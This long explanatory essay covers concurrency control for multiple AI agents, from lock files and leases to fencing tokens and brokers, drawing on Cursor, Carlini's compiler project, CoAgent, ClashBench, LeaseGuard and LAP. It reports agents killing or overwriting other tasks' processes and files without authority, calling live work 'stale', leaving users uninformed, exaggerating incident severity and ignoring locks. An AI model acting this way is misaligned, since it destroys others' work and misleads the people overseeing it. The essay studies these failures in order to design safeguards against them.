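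Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. In 2026 it published two accounts of an experiment in which hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser. Cursor was reporting on its own system, and in neither account did it explain how it measured the throughput figures below.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first design in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through one file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their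 time waiting.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin later put the figure at one to three. He also wrote that the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant, and that more prompting didn't help.

An expiry time would free the locks that agents never released, but it would not stop agents from writing without the lock. The lock was only advisory, like Chubby's, so the file accepted every write.

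The agents wait for a different reason, which is that a model may hold the lock while it thinks for a minute between reading the file and writing to it. An ordinary program would hold such a lock for milliseconds. Suppose an agent holds the lock for h minutes per task and works without it for w minutes. Any number of agents together can finish at most (h + w)/h times as many tasks as one agent alone. If h is 1 and w is 9, the limit is ten times as many. By this simple model, a limit of two or three means that Cursor's agents held the lock for a third to a half of the time each task took.

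### Optimistic writes

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Agents read the file without a lock, and a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. A check like this would have stopped the old DNS plan at AWS. Lin found this approach simpler and more robust than locking. Agents could no longer forget to release a lock, and one that died could no longer block the whole file, though any task it had claimed would presumably still have been marked as claimed.

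With twenty agents updating one file, this check can also reject harmless writes. If A tries to claim task 12 just after B has claimed task 40, the file has changed and A must try again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes three things a system could check before accepting an agent's write: whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, or whether the fact the write depends on still holds. For A's claim, the third check would test whether task 12 still has no holder. B's claim on task 40 doesn't affect that, so A's write would go through.

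Optimistic writes reduced the overhead but left the agents confused about how to coordinate. Lin also noticed that no agent took responsibility for hard problems. The agents made small, safe changes and avoided conflict, so the project went for long periods without progress. A better lock would not have solved this, and Cursor changed the agents' roles instead.

| Design | What it improved | What it left |
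|---|---|---|
| Shared file with a lock | Agents that used the lock properly couldn't claim the same task | Unreleased and ignored locks, and long waits |
| Shared file with optimistic writes | Agents waited less and had no lock to forget | Confusion, and nobody to take on large tasks |
| A planner, an executor in charge, workers and a judge | One agent was responsible for the result, and workers could concentrate on their tasks | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan was hard to change |
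| An executor that also planned | The plan could change at any time | The executor had too many jobs, stopped agents for no reason and declared the work finished too early |
| Several levels of planners, and workers with their own copies | The system ran for a week without intervention | Some overlapping edits and a small, steady number of errors |

In Cursor's final design, a planner creates tasks. Each worker takes one, works on its own copy of the code and returns a single report when done. The workers don't communicate with each other. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

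This arrangement makes a silent worker much less of a problem, because the worker holds nothing that the others need and the system can give its task to another worker. If the first worker was still working, the project ends up with two solutions to one task, and an agent must combine them or throw one away. That costs money, but the late worker hasn't damaged the others' work.

Cursor could also tolerate mistakes. When it required every commit (a recorded set of changes) to be fully correct, one small error could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. It now lets agents commit faulty code, and Lin suggests a separate clean-up before release. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. Accepting faulty commits is reasonable for code that nobody is using yet, but not for the production database in the earlier examples.

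Some controlled evidence supports giving agents separate copies. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for treating agents' coordination failures as concurrency problems, cites a study of a system called CAID. In that study, agents with isolated copies scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5%.

### Claims in a git repository

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, combined separate copies with locks. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. This too is a self-report on a single project, and Carlini calls the harness a very early research prototype.

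Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and pushed its commits to a shared repository in git, a system that stores a project's history. To claim a task, an agent put a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. After finishing the work, it pulled the other agents' changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result and removed the file.

Git normally rejects a push from a copy that lacks the latest commits. If A and B try to claim the same task and A's push arrives first, git rejects B's. B then pulls, finds A's file and picks another task.

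Git refuses B's push whenever A has pushed commits that B doesn't have, even if A only corrected a comment, so B still has to check whether the task is taken. Both agents must also give the task's file the same name, because git treats `parse_if_statement.txt` and `if_parsing.txt` as separate files even when they refer to the same job.

Claims didn't help when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini divided the work with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then found different bugs.

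### When the agent with the claim dies

Carlini describes no expiry for claims. If an agent dies, its claim file stays in the shared repository. The harness runs in a loop, so it starts a new session in a fresh, sealed-off container with none of the old session's memory. The new session finds the file but can't tell whether the agent that wrote it is still working. If it respects the claim, the task stays unfinished until someone deletes the file.

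An agent once accidentally shut itself down with a command that ended every program of a certain type, including the loop that was running the agent. Carlini doesn't mention whether the agent held a claim at the time.

Other designers include a time limit for this case. *Token Coherence* (2026) presents a protocol for keeping agents' copies of shared data consistent. Its formal verification assumes that no agent crashes while it has the exclusive right to change something. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold where operators frequently replace their agents, and relies on a time-limited lease to free the lock a crashed agent leaves behind.

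But suppose Carlini's agents did clear away old claims. Git's refusal of out-of-date pushes looks like protection against the previous claimant, but it isn't a fence:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims the parser task, starts work and goes silent | |
| 2 | | Deletes A's claim, pushes its own and starts work |
| 3 | Resumes, finishes the parser and pushes. Git refuses, because A's copy lacks B's commit | |
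| 4 | Pulls, merges and pushes again. Git accepts | Is still working on the parser |
| 5 | Removes the claim file, as it does after every task. The file is now B's | Still believes that it holds the claim |
| 6 | | Finishes, and has to merge its parser with A's |

After step 5, a third agent could claim the parser too. Git checks only whether A has the latest commits, which any agent can get by pulling. A fencing token would have stopped A at step 4, because A would still have had the lower number after pulling. Merging is part of A's normal routine, so A may not notice that it has lost the task.

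A git repository can run a program that inspects each push, and this program could reject any push without the current claim number. But Carlini's harness mounts the shared repository as a folder in every agent's container, so an agent that can push to the folder can probably also change the program. The check would have to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

*HearthNet* (2026), a system in which agents run a smart home, also keeps its records in git. If a returning agent sends a command based on an old commit or an expired lease, the agent in charge rejects the command. The returning agent must then update its copy and request a new authorization, whereas in Carlini's scheme updating the copy is enough.

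### Who should renew an agent's lease

An agent holding a lease has to know the time, but Carlini writes that "Claude can't tell time" and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. To address this, his harness offers a fast option that runs only 1% or 10% of the tests.

A model also does nothing between requests, which is a more basic obstacle than its poor sense of time. If it starts a 20-minute test, it can't renew a five-minute lease while it waits, even if it knows exactly when the lease ends. The harness keeps running during the test and can read the computer's clock.

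So the harness should handle the lease. It would acquire the lease before giving the model the task, renew it on a timer, and attach the fencing token to each request. Before every tool call, it would check that enough time is left on the lease, using the margins worked out earlier for paused holders. If it couldn't renew the lease, it would refuse further tool calls and stop any command still running. When the session ended, for whatever reason, it would release the lease only after making sure that nothing the agent had started was still running.

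The model then couldn't forget a lock or take one twice. It also couldn't write without the lock, if every route to the resource goes through the harness. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a model must be far more capable to manage locks itself than to work with locks the system enforces.

A timer in the harness will renew the lease whether or not the model is making progress. If the model keeps repeating the same failed edit, no other agent can take the task as long as the harness is working. Carlini's agent that runs tests for hours would keep its lease the whole time.

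Designers of other systems have noticed this gap. In *HPC-vQPU* (2026), which manages jobs on supercomputers, a heartbeat shows only that the owner is present and knows which work it owns. The draft standard by Gosmar and colleagues requires every server to use the same rules to distinguish a stalled agent from an unreachable one.

The harness still needs a way to recognise a stall. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* describes Symphony, a published design for a harness that takes tasks from a project board, gives each one to a coding agent, and restarts agents that crash or stall. According to AllThings.How, Symphony treats an agent as stalled when too much time has passed since its last event. It also keeps the record of claims itself and won't start a task that is already claimed or running.

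The time since an agent's last event is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable sign of whether the agent is stuck. A large program that takes 40 minutes to compile may produce no events, so the harness restarts an agent that was working. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps without making progress produces events constantly, so it is never caught.

Two limits seem better. A short lease, renewed by the timer, would show that the harness is alive. A second, longer limit would run from the last result the harness can check itself, such as a newly passing test. When it ran out, the harness would stop the agent's tools and then give up the lease, which is safer than letting the lease lapse while the agent is still working. Somebody would still have to choose the longer limit, and a hard bug can take hours without any visible result.

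If the harness's own machine freezes, the lease simply expires, and the next holder again needs the resource to reject old tokens.

### Task status in Claude Code

Anthropic has since added a teamwork feature to Claude Code, described in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The feature is experimental and off by default. A lead session creates a list of tasks, each of which is pending, in progress or completed. The lead can assign tasks to other sessions, called teammates, or a teammate can claim the next free task. A task that depends on others can't be claimed until those are complete.

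Claude Code locks a file while a teammate claims a task, so that two teammates can't claim the same task at once. The lock needs to last only until the claim is made. After that, the task's "in progress" status keeps others from claiming it, and the teammate that claimed it is responsible for changing that status.

Anthropic lists as a known limitation that teammates can fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The user has to fix this manually, by checking whether the work is done and then either correcting the status or telling the lead to nudge the teammate. This is a milder form of Cursor's forgotten lock, since it holds up only the dependent tasks.

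Claude Code can catch some of these cases. It can run a user's script when a teammate is about to go idle, and the script can send the teammate back to work, so it could check for a task the teammate has left "in progress". Claude Code also notifies the lead that a teammate has failed if the teammate's turn ends because the model service returned an error. Neither the script nor the notification helps if a teammate hangs without going idle.

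Anthropic suggests starting a replacement if a teammate stops after an error. The replacement may find half-finished edits, and if the old teammate is still active, both may edit the same files. Even if the old teammate is asked to shut down first, it finishes its current model request or tool call before stopping. Anthropic warns that two teammates editing one file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each its own set of files.

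### Two-phase locking and deadlock

A task often involves more than one resource, and the standard way to handle this in databases is two-phase locking. In its strict form, a program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps all of them until it has finished. Several programs can hold a shared lock on the same resource, but an exclusive lock keeps out every other program. The outcome is serializable, meaning it is the same as if the programs had run one after another in some order.

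Holding read locks until an agent finishes can cause deadlock. Suppose A and B have both read the settings file and the customer table, so each holds a read lock on both. A then tries to change the settings and B tries to change the table. Each waits for the other to release a read lock, but neither will do so until it has finished.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how language models handle this kind of situation. It used the Dining Philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five diners sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat. Each diner was a copy of the same model, and in each round it could take a fork, put its forks down or wait.

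When all five diners acted at once and couldn't communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Diners that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13%. Identical models tend to make the same choice at the same time, which makes deadlock more likely.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

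| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Five diners, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| An instruction that even-numbered diners take the right fork first and odd-numbered diners the left | 0% |
| Ten diners instead of five | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as about 16%. The runs are also too few to distinguish GPT-5.2 from random play. The test counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no diner has two, even though a diner could still put one down. All of these models now have successors, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the changes.

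Letting the diners act in turn brought the failure rate to 0% for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%, mainly because the diners waited so much that time ran out.

One paragraph of instructions solved the problem in DPBench, whereas Cursor found that more prompting didn't help. This may be because DPBench's software stopped a diner from taking a fork that another diner held, so the models only had to follow a rule about the order. Cursor's agents also had to operate the lock properly, and could ignore it. This suggests that a prompt can tell agents in which order to take their locks, but that software should enforce the locks.

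None of this covers an agent that dies while holding a lock. The order rule prevents agents from waiting on each other in a circle, but any agent that needs a dead agent's lock will still wait for as long as the lock lasts.

### The case against both methods when work takes minutes

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither two-phase locking nor plain optimistic control suits AI agents. A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent may work for minutes or hours, and under two-phase locking it keeps others out of whatever it has locked for all that time. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole codebase, so they collect many locks and deadlocks become routine.

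Under full optimistic control, a program keeps its changes in a private buffer until it finishes. The system then checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, it discards the program's changes and the program starts again. The longer a job takes, the more likely this becomes. Suppose others change something the agent has read at random moments, once every 30 minutes on average. Each attempt at a job that takes T minutes then succeeds with probability e^(−T/30), so the job needs e^(T/30) attempts on average. A one-second job almost always succeeds the first time. A 30-minute job succeeds on 37% of attempts and needs 2.7 on average, and a two-hour job needs about 55.

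Many of the changes that force a restart don't affect the agent's work. For example, if another agent adds a line to a log that A has read, A's work is still valid, but a simple check discards it anyway.

An agent repairing a live system also can't buffer its changes, because it has to see their effect before deciding what to do next. And when an ordinary locking system has to break a deadlock, it can't always undo what an agent has done.

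Lyu and colleagues also show that giving each agent its own things to change, as Anthropic advises, isn't always enough. In one of their runs on a Kubernetes cluster, agent A had to repair three services that were running a faulty version, and agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them. A listed the affected services before B's copy existed, and B read which version to copy before A had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left on the faulty version. The two agents never changed the same object, and the result would have been correct if either had finished before the other began.

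### How CoAgent works

CoAgent lets agents work at the same time and tells them when something they relied on has changed. Every tool call goes through its software, and every tool must declare what it reads and writes. The algorithm, called MTPO, works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a rank at the start. The final result must be the same as if the agents had run one after another in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it gets the value left by itself and lower-ranked agents, even if a higher-ranked agent has already changed it.
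3. A write takes effect immediately. If a higher-ranked agent has already written to the same object, CoAgent usually undoes the later-ranked write, applies the new one and puts the writes back in rank order.
4. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the higher-ranked agent. Its model decides whether the change matters, and repairs only the affected part of its work.
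5. An action that can't be undone, such as a payment, waits until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

In the example, A has the lower rank. When A repairs the service, B receives a notice with the new version and changes the trial copy with one command instead of creating it again.

The notices go in only one direction to prevent endless corrections. Suppose A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. If each learned of the other's changes, every correction would trigger another. With ranks, A calculates x once, B adjusts y to the new x, and both are finished.

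### What the tests found

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks, running each method ten times on each pair. Half the tasks were set in a simulated office, and half were repairs to a live cluster. The last column gives the time for the trial-copy example.

| Method | Average speed | Token cost | Main result | Trial-copy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | The standard for comparison | 50.2 seconds |
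| Both at once, no control | About 1.5 | About 1 | Only 13% of trials correct | 31.8 seconds, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 seconds |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 seconds |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | About 5% fewer correct trials than one after the other | 32.8 seconds |

In the example, optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of B's work, whereas CoAgent's repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change. CoAgent's errors came from the model. In five of its 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered.

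This is a controlled test, but CoAgent's own designers ran it and chose the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. Locking and optimistic control would look much better on tasks that rarely collide. The test also used only two agents at a time and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. Even the slowest run of the example took only about a minute, so the results don't directly show what happens in jobs that last hours, though waiting and restarting should waste more time as jobs get longer.

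CoAgent needs a record of what each agent reads and writes, which it can't get if an agent has an unrestricted command line. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier system, S-Bus, which inferred agents' reads from their network traffic and missed 74% of them. CoAgent therefore has a second agent that builds approved tools on request. In a separate test on 71 cluster tasks, agents with these tools solved 63, compared with 45 for agents with an unrestricted command line, and took 20% less time. That test measured the benefit of the tools, not the concurrency control.

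CoAgent's notices are an advantage over a plain lock when an agent goes silent and then resumes, because they arrive before its next action and tell it what changed while it was away. But CoAgent's guarantee assumes that every agent eventually finishes and responds correctly to its notices. Lyu and colleagues don't describe how to replace an agent that does neither. If A has the lower rank and never finishes, B can't make its payment, and CoAgent still has to determine whether A has stopped.

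## LeaseGuard and LAP: leases held by AI agents

In the earlier cases, a lock service, a cluster manager or a harness usually decided when a new holder could take over. An AI agent with wide access to a machine can bypass that decision by stopping whatever is using the port, file or disk space it needs.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, agent A has just downloaded a large dataset when agent B tries to install a package and finds the disk full. B empties the downloads folder, and A has to download the dataset again.

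### How often agents displace a running task

ClashBench has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource, from database locks and network ports to graphics memory and meeting rooms. In each case, task A is already doing useful work when an agent receives a request for task B, which needs something A is using. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if B worked when the resource was free, failed or ran too slowly while a healthy A occupied it, and worked again once A released it. The agent has the system privileges to stop A, but by default it isn't told whether it may. It could instead look for a way to run both tasks, or explain the conflict and let the user choose.

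The team ran 17 models in three harnesses, which gave 30 combinations. In 44.5% of runs, B succeeded and A failed its health check. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code (25.2%) and highest for Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness (61.2%).

| What A and B both need | Example | Runs in which B succeeded and A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A lock or lease | A deployment lock | 54.5% |
| Something any task can overwrite | A shared settings file | 54.3% |
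| A name that only one task can use | A network port | 48.6% |
| Part of a fixed quota | Database connections | 46.5% |
| Capacity that tasks share | Processor time | 13.9% |

An explicit lock gave A no more protection than a file that anyone could overwrite.

Agents recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with A anyway. Some described a task that was still running as a leftover. One agent called an audio file a "stale" placeholder and replaced it while a recorder was still writing to it. Another called two training jobs "stale GPU allocations" and later killed them. A third found a lock file belonging to a running Git process and wrote, "Let me clear the lock file and try again".

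A lock file left by a dead process looks the same as one whose owner is busy, so this resembles the false suspicion that a timeout can produce. But the agents' mistake was less excusable than that of a server cut off by a broken network, because A was on the same machine and they had the privileges to inspect it.

Xie and colleagues then added an instruction saying that the environment was shared and asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work, but B still displaced A in 38.2% of runs. They also found that in 31.9% of runs where the agent deliberately displaced A and completed B, its final answer to the user mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it, so anyone waiting for A would find only that it had stopped.

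Every run in ClashBench contains a conflict, so the figures don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. Most combinations of case, model, harness and instruction also ran only once.

### Permission and authority

An operating system checks whether an agent's account may stop a process, but it has no record of whether the agent's task justifies stopping that process. Organisations usually grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while the work they assign may change every hour.

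*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested this gap with pairs of agents. Each agent had its own job and the technical permission to interfere with the other's. Three older models never interfered when the software left that action off the list of options, even though the tool for it was available. Kanchi then listed the action, stated its benefit and rewarded each agent for doing better than the other. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs.

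ClashBench didn't include those two models, so newer agents may do better on it. But the same agent can behave differently when its options change, which makes good behaviour a weak safeguard for a production database.

*LeaseGuard*, published in September 2026 and unrelated to the Raft database paper of the same name, puts the safeguard in software. It centrally distinguishes permission to perform an operation from authority to displace an owner. An agent that is allowed to stop processes in general may still need separate authority to stop one that somebody else's healthy task depends on.

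Some systems for human users already make this distinction. In the control software that the ALICE O2 Group documents for a particle detector at CERN, taking another user's lock by force requires a higher role than taking a free one. The software also asks users to confirm before they release the lock on an active detector.

### How LeaseGuard decides

LeaseGuard depends on mediation, which means that every action on a resource must go through a broker that can refuse it. The broker is an ordinary program between the model and its tools. For each protected resource, it keeps a lease that records the holder's task and account, an expiry time, a test of the holder's health, and how far others may share the resource.

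Suppose A runs a web server on port 8080, and B wants to kill A's server and start its own there. The broker proceeds as follows:

1. It identifies the resource. Different names for the same file or process lead to one entry, so B can't avoid the lease by using another name. If the broker can't identify the resource, it refuses the action.
2. It looks for a lease. If there is none, or if B holds every lease on the resource, the action goes ahead.
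3. It tests A's health at that moment. If A has crashed, its lease no longer counts.
4. It classifies the action by its effect on A. The action may be harmless, slow A down or destroy A's work, for example.
5. It decides. A harmless action goes ahead, and one that would slow A down goes ahead within a limit if a safe limit exists. A destructive action needs a one-time override. Without one, the broker offers an alternative, such as another port, tells B to wait, or asks for an override.

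The override is a signed token that names the requester, its task, the operation and the resource, and expires after a set time. General permission to use the command line is not enough without it. Someone with the authority can still have A removed, and the broker keeps a record.

The paper states the intended guarantee as a logical rule. In words, it is:

action admitted + lease active + A healthy + requester is not the holder + no override → A is still healthy afterwards.

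These steps also offer some protection after a handover. If A resumes after B has taken over and registered its own lease, the broker treats A as an agent without the lease and blocks it from destroying B's work. This resembles a fencing token check. But the broker checks an action only before it starts, so it wouldn't stop one it had admitted while A still held the lease.

### The test against four alternatives

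The paper tests LeaseGuard on 60 newly written conflicts, twelve of each kind that ClashBench defines. Two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, each chose an action from a fixed list. The table combines the two models' results, so each row covers 120 runs.

| Condition | A displaced without authority | B completed | B completed and A unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
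| Prompt asking the model to preserve existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Mutex | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The list of forbidden operations protected A mostly by preventing B from doing its job. It blocked operations by name, whether or not anyone was using the resource.

The mutex, a simple lock that let the broker consider only one request for a resource at a time, had exactly the same results as no guard. B waited its turn, received approval to kill A's server, and killed it, because the mutex didn't record that the port belonged to A. Keeping the mutex locked while B killed the server wouldn't have helped, since the server would still have died.

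The tested mutex had no owner, so this isn't evidence against locks in general. A would have survived if it had held an exclusive lock for as long as its server ran and the broker had refused everyone else.

LeaseGuard's 0% rate of unauthorised displacement comes from fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on how well a model judges the conflict. The broker also blocked every unauthorised displacement in a separate scripted test without a model. The 91.7% safe completion rate depends heavily on giving the model a second choice. The model got one in 81 of the 120 runs and completed B safely in 73 of those. Without these 73, the rate would have been 31%. None of the other conditions included a second choice, so the comparison with the prompt measures the combined effect of the guard and the extra attempt.

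The broker makes 95% of its decisions in less than 0.2 milliseconds, but a second choice adds another call to the model, which took one to three seconds here.

The evidence is also limited because the models were tiny by current standards and the fixed list gave them no way around the broker. A coding agent with an unrestricted command line might bypass the broker, and LeaseGuard doesn't claim to cover that case. Each conflict had only one existing holder, and the tests didn't cover long-running leases or records spread over several machines.

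The broker must also reliably identify who is asking. Its first version accepted a task's identifier as proof of ownership, so an agent could pose as A and destroy A's work. The version in the table also checks the account.

An agent can also harm another without touching anything that belongs to it. In Kanchi's simulated queue of security incidents, two guards blocked every action an agent took on another agent's incident, but neither detected when an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to push the other's back in the queue. LeaseGuard would catch this only if the shared place in the queue had a lease and the broker classified the false severity as a way of taking that place.

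### A healthy holder that misses a renewal

LeaseGuard's stress tests include a healthy task that hasn't renewed its lease. After the lease expired, the broker admitted an action that destroyed the task, and A lost its work. This didn't violate the guarantee, which covers only active leases.

This is a serious gap for AI agents because they can miss a renewal while working normally. If A's harness restarts or its connection to the broker fails, B could find that the lease has expired while the migration A started is still running.

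The paper suggests more reliable renewal, a trusted supervisor that can confirm the holder's state, or health-aware expiry. Under health-aware expiry, the broker tests the holder's health before it treats an expired lease as free. In its simplest form, this would change one of the four possible cases:

| Lease | Holder | LeaseGuard as tested | With health-aware expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Healthy | Protects A | Protects A |
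| Active | Unhealthy | Lets B take over | Lets B take over |
| Expired | Healthy | Lets B take over | Protects A |
| Expired | Unhealthy | Lets B take over | Lets B take over |

In the last column, the expiry time no longer matters. The outcome depends entirely on the health test, so the test has to be good.

On a single machine, it can be, because the broker can check whether A's process exists and whether its server answers. If A runs on another machine, the broker again can't tell from a missing reply whether A has stopped. LeaseGuard's test has only two results, healthy and unhealthy, so somebody must decide which one a missing reply counts as. Protecting A for a limited further period would bring back the timeout.

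The test must also cover everything the holder has started, such as a migration script still running after A's harness has crashed. An agent stuck on the same failed edit may pass every test, and B could then displace it only with an override.

### Leases on laboratory instruments

Health is harder to define when the resource is a furnace or an X-ray machine. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol through which AI agents would reserve and operate laboratory instruments. Version 0.1, published in June 2026, is a design with no implementation or tests.

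In LAP, a program called an Instrument Agent controls each instrument and checks the leases on it. All commands pass through this program, so it can reject commands from an earlier leaseholder, as the file server in Gray and Cheriton's design could.

An exclusive lease gives one agent the sole right to submit tasks that change the instrument's state. Shared-read leases let several agents monitor the instrument. Neither kind can start while the other is active, so an agent that is only watching can delay an experiment. An agent whose request fails learns who holds the lease and when it expires.

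If the holder doesn't renew its lease in time, the instrument becomes free. Each new grant raises an epoch number, which serves as a fencing token.

A lease can also carry a budget cap. In the specification's example, an X-ray scan costs $8. A cap of $40 would allow five scans, and the Instrument Agent would refuse the sixth.

Zhu and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that SiLA 2, an established standard for connecting laboratory devices, has no concept of exclusive reservation. SiLA's *WIP* (2021), a code example proposed for the project's Python software, demonstrates a feature called LockController.

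### An experiment that outlasts its lease

LAP specifies that an instrument is freed when its lease lapses, but not what happens to an experiment still running on it. Its description of a task's possible states covers equipment faults, missing samples and emergency stops, but not expiry. Under LAP's pre-emption rule, when a laboratory's coordinating program takes an instrument away from its holder, the holder gets a notice and its running task is cancelled. LAP does not extend this rule to expiry.

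Suppose A starts a 20-minute X-ray scan with eight minutes left on its lease, then goes silent. When that lease expires, B may receive the next one with 12 minutes of the scan still to go. A developer could make B's task wait, which would use up part of B's lease, or cancel A's scan, which might waste the sample because the specification's example marks this scan as consuming it. Both designs would fit the specification, so an agent couldn't know in advance which to expect.

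A lease may also lapse while a task is paused, because LAP lets a task wait until a sample arrives, a fault clears or a person approves a hazardous step. The approval is a signed token that names the task, the instrument and the exact settings, but not the epoch. A person could therefore approve A's laser treatment after B has taken over, and the token would still be valid. To prevent this, the Instrument Agent would have to check the lease again before starting the laser, but LAP requires a valid lease only when an agent submits the task.

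An older standard, the OPC Foundation's rules for locking industrial devices, handles running operations better. The timer restarts only after the last activity caused by the holder has finished. The device also refuses a new lock while any operation that the lock would prevent is still running. Under these rules, B would have to wait for A's scan to end and for the timer to run out.

An operation that never ends could then keep the device locked. The rules let an administrator break the lock in this case, with a warning that the device may be in an inconsistent state. LAP would benefit from similar rules. An Instrument Agent may control an OPC device, but LAP also covers instruments without such locks.

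### What the next user needs

An instrument may be unfit for use even after the experiment has ended. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, who ran their own control software in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, describe several reasons:

- Heat. A machine that seals sample plates stays hot after use, so neither a person nor another device should take over until it has cooled.
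- Settling time. One incubator's manual recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature.
- Calibration. Sensors drift, and an instrument can report the right temperature while the real one is wrong.
- Materials. Nobody can undo the use of a chemical or the contamination of a sample.
- Unknown commands. After a communication timeout, a control script may not know whether a command ran fully, partly or not at all.

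Their software keeps a central record of the laboratory's state and checks it before each step. For example, it sets a heater to 80°C only if the heater is free, that temperature is within the safe range and the heater's calibration allows it.

LAP includes some of these checks. It rejects a task if the instrument's calibration has expired or the settings exceed the instrument's limits, and it requires safety interlocks, such as a closed door. But these checks apply to tasks, and the rules for granting a lease don't require the instrument to be cool or empty, so B could receive a furnace that still contains A's hot sample.

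A stored record can also show an instrument as busy when it isn't. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes laboratory robot software that refuses requests to set up new work during an experimental campaign or maintenance. But an experiment can stop without signalling the software, and the record will then show a running campaign forever unless something corrects it. B therefore needs evidence from the instrument that A has finished, and can't rely on the record alone.

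Other proposals keep that evidence, or the decision about a running experiment, with the laboratory. *Clarus* (2026) suggests combining each lease with execution logs and a record of the resource's state before and after use. If A's session ended without the after-use record, the next user would know that the instrument needed inspecting. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), software claims the instrument for a request, but the laboratory still controls operations already in progress.

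A safer rule for LAP would separate the end of A's lease from the start of B's. When A's lease expired, A could submit no more tasks, but B would have to wait until the following steps were complete:

1. The instrument reports that A's operation has finished or has reached a safe stopping point.
2. The Instrument Agent cancels A's waiting tasks and any approvals for them.
3. A technician or robot removes A's sample and records where it went.
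4. Sensors and calibration records show that the instrument is ready.
5. The Instrument Agent grants B the lease with a higher epoch.

B would lose 12 minutes to A's unfinished scan, plus the time for the sample and the checks. If A had started a three-day experiment, waiting might do more harm than ending the experiment early. Somebody at the laboratory would then need the authority to stop it and know how to do so safely.

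## Atomix and crash tests: settling what the silent agent had begun

An agent that takes over an office job may be unable to see what the old agent's last action did, because that action went to an outside company. Suppose agent A has to order 20 laptops. At 14:01 its harness writes "sending order" in a shared record and sends the order to a supplier. At 14:02 A goes silent, and agent B takes over the job. Even if somebody has switched off A's machine, B can't tell from the record whether the supplier has the order.

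*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes five things that may have happened to such a request. The table shows how many laptops the company ends up ordering in each case.

| What happened to A's order | If B repeats it | If B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 20 | 0 |
| The supplier accepted it, but the reply was lost | 40 | 20 |
| It is still on its way | 40 | 20 |
| The supplier processed only the first half | 30 | 10 |
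| The network delivered it twice | 60 | 40 |

Neither choice is right in every row, and only the supplier can provide evidence of which row applies. Deployments have the same problem, since repeating one may apply the same database change twice and skipping it may leave the old version in use.

### Why checking first may not be enough

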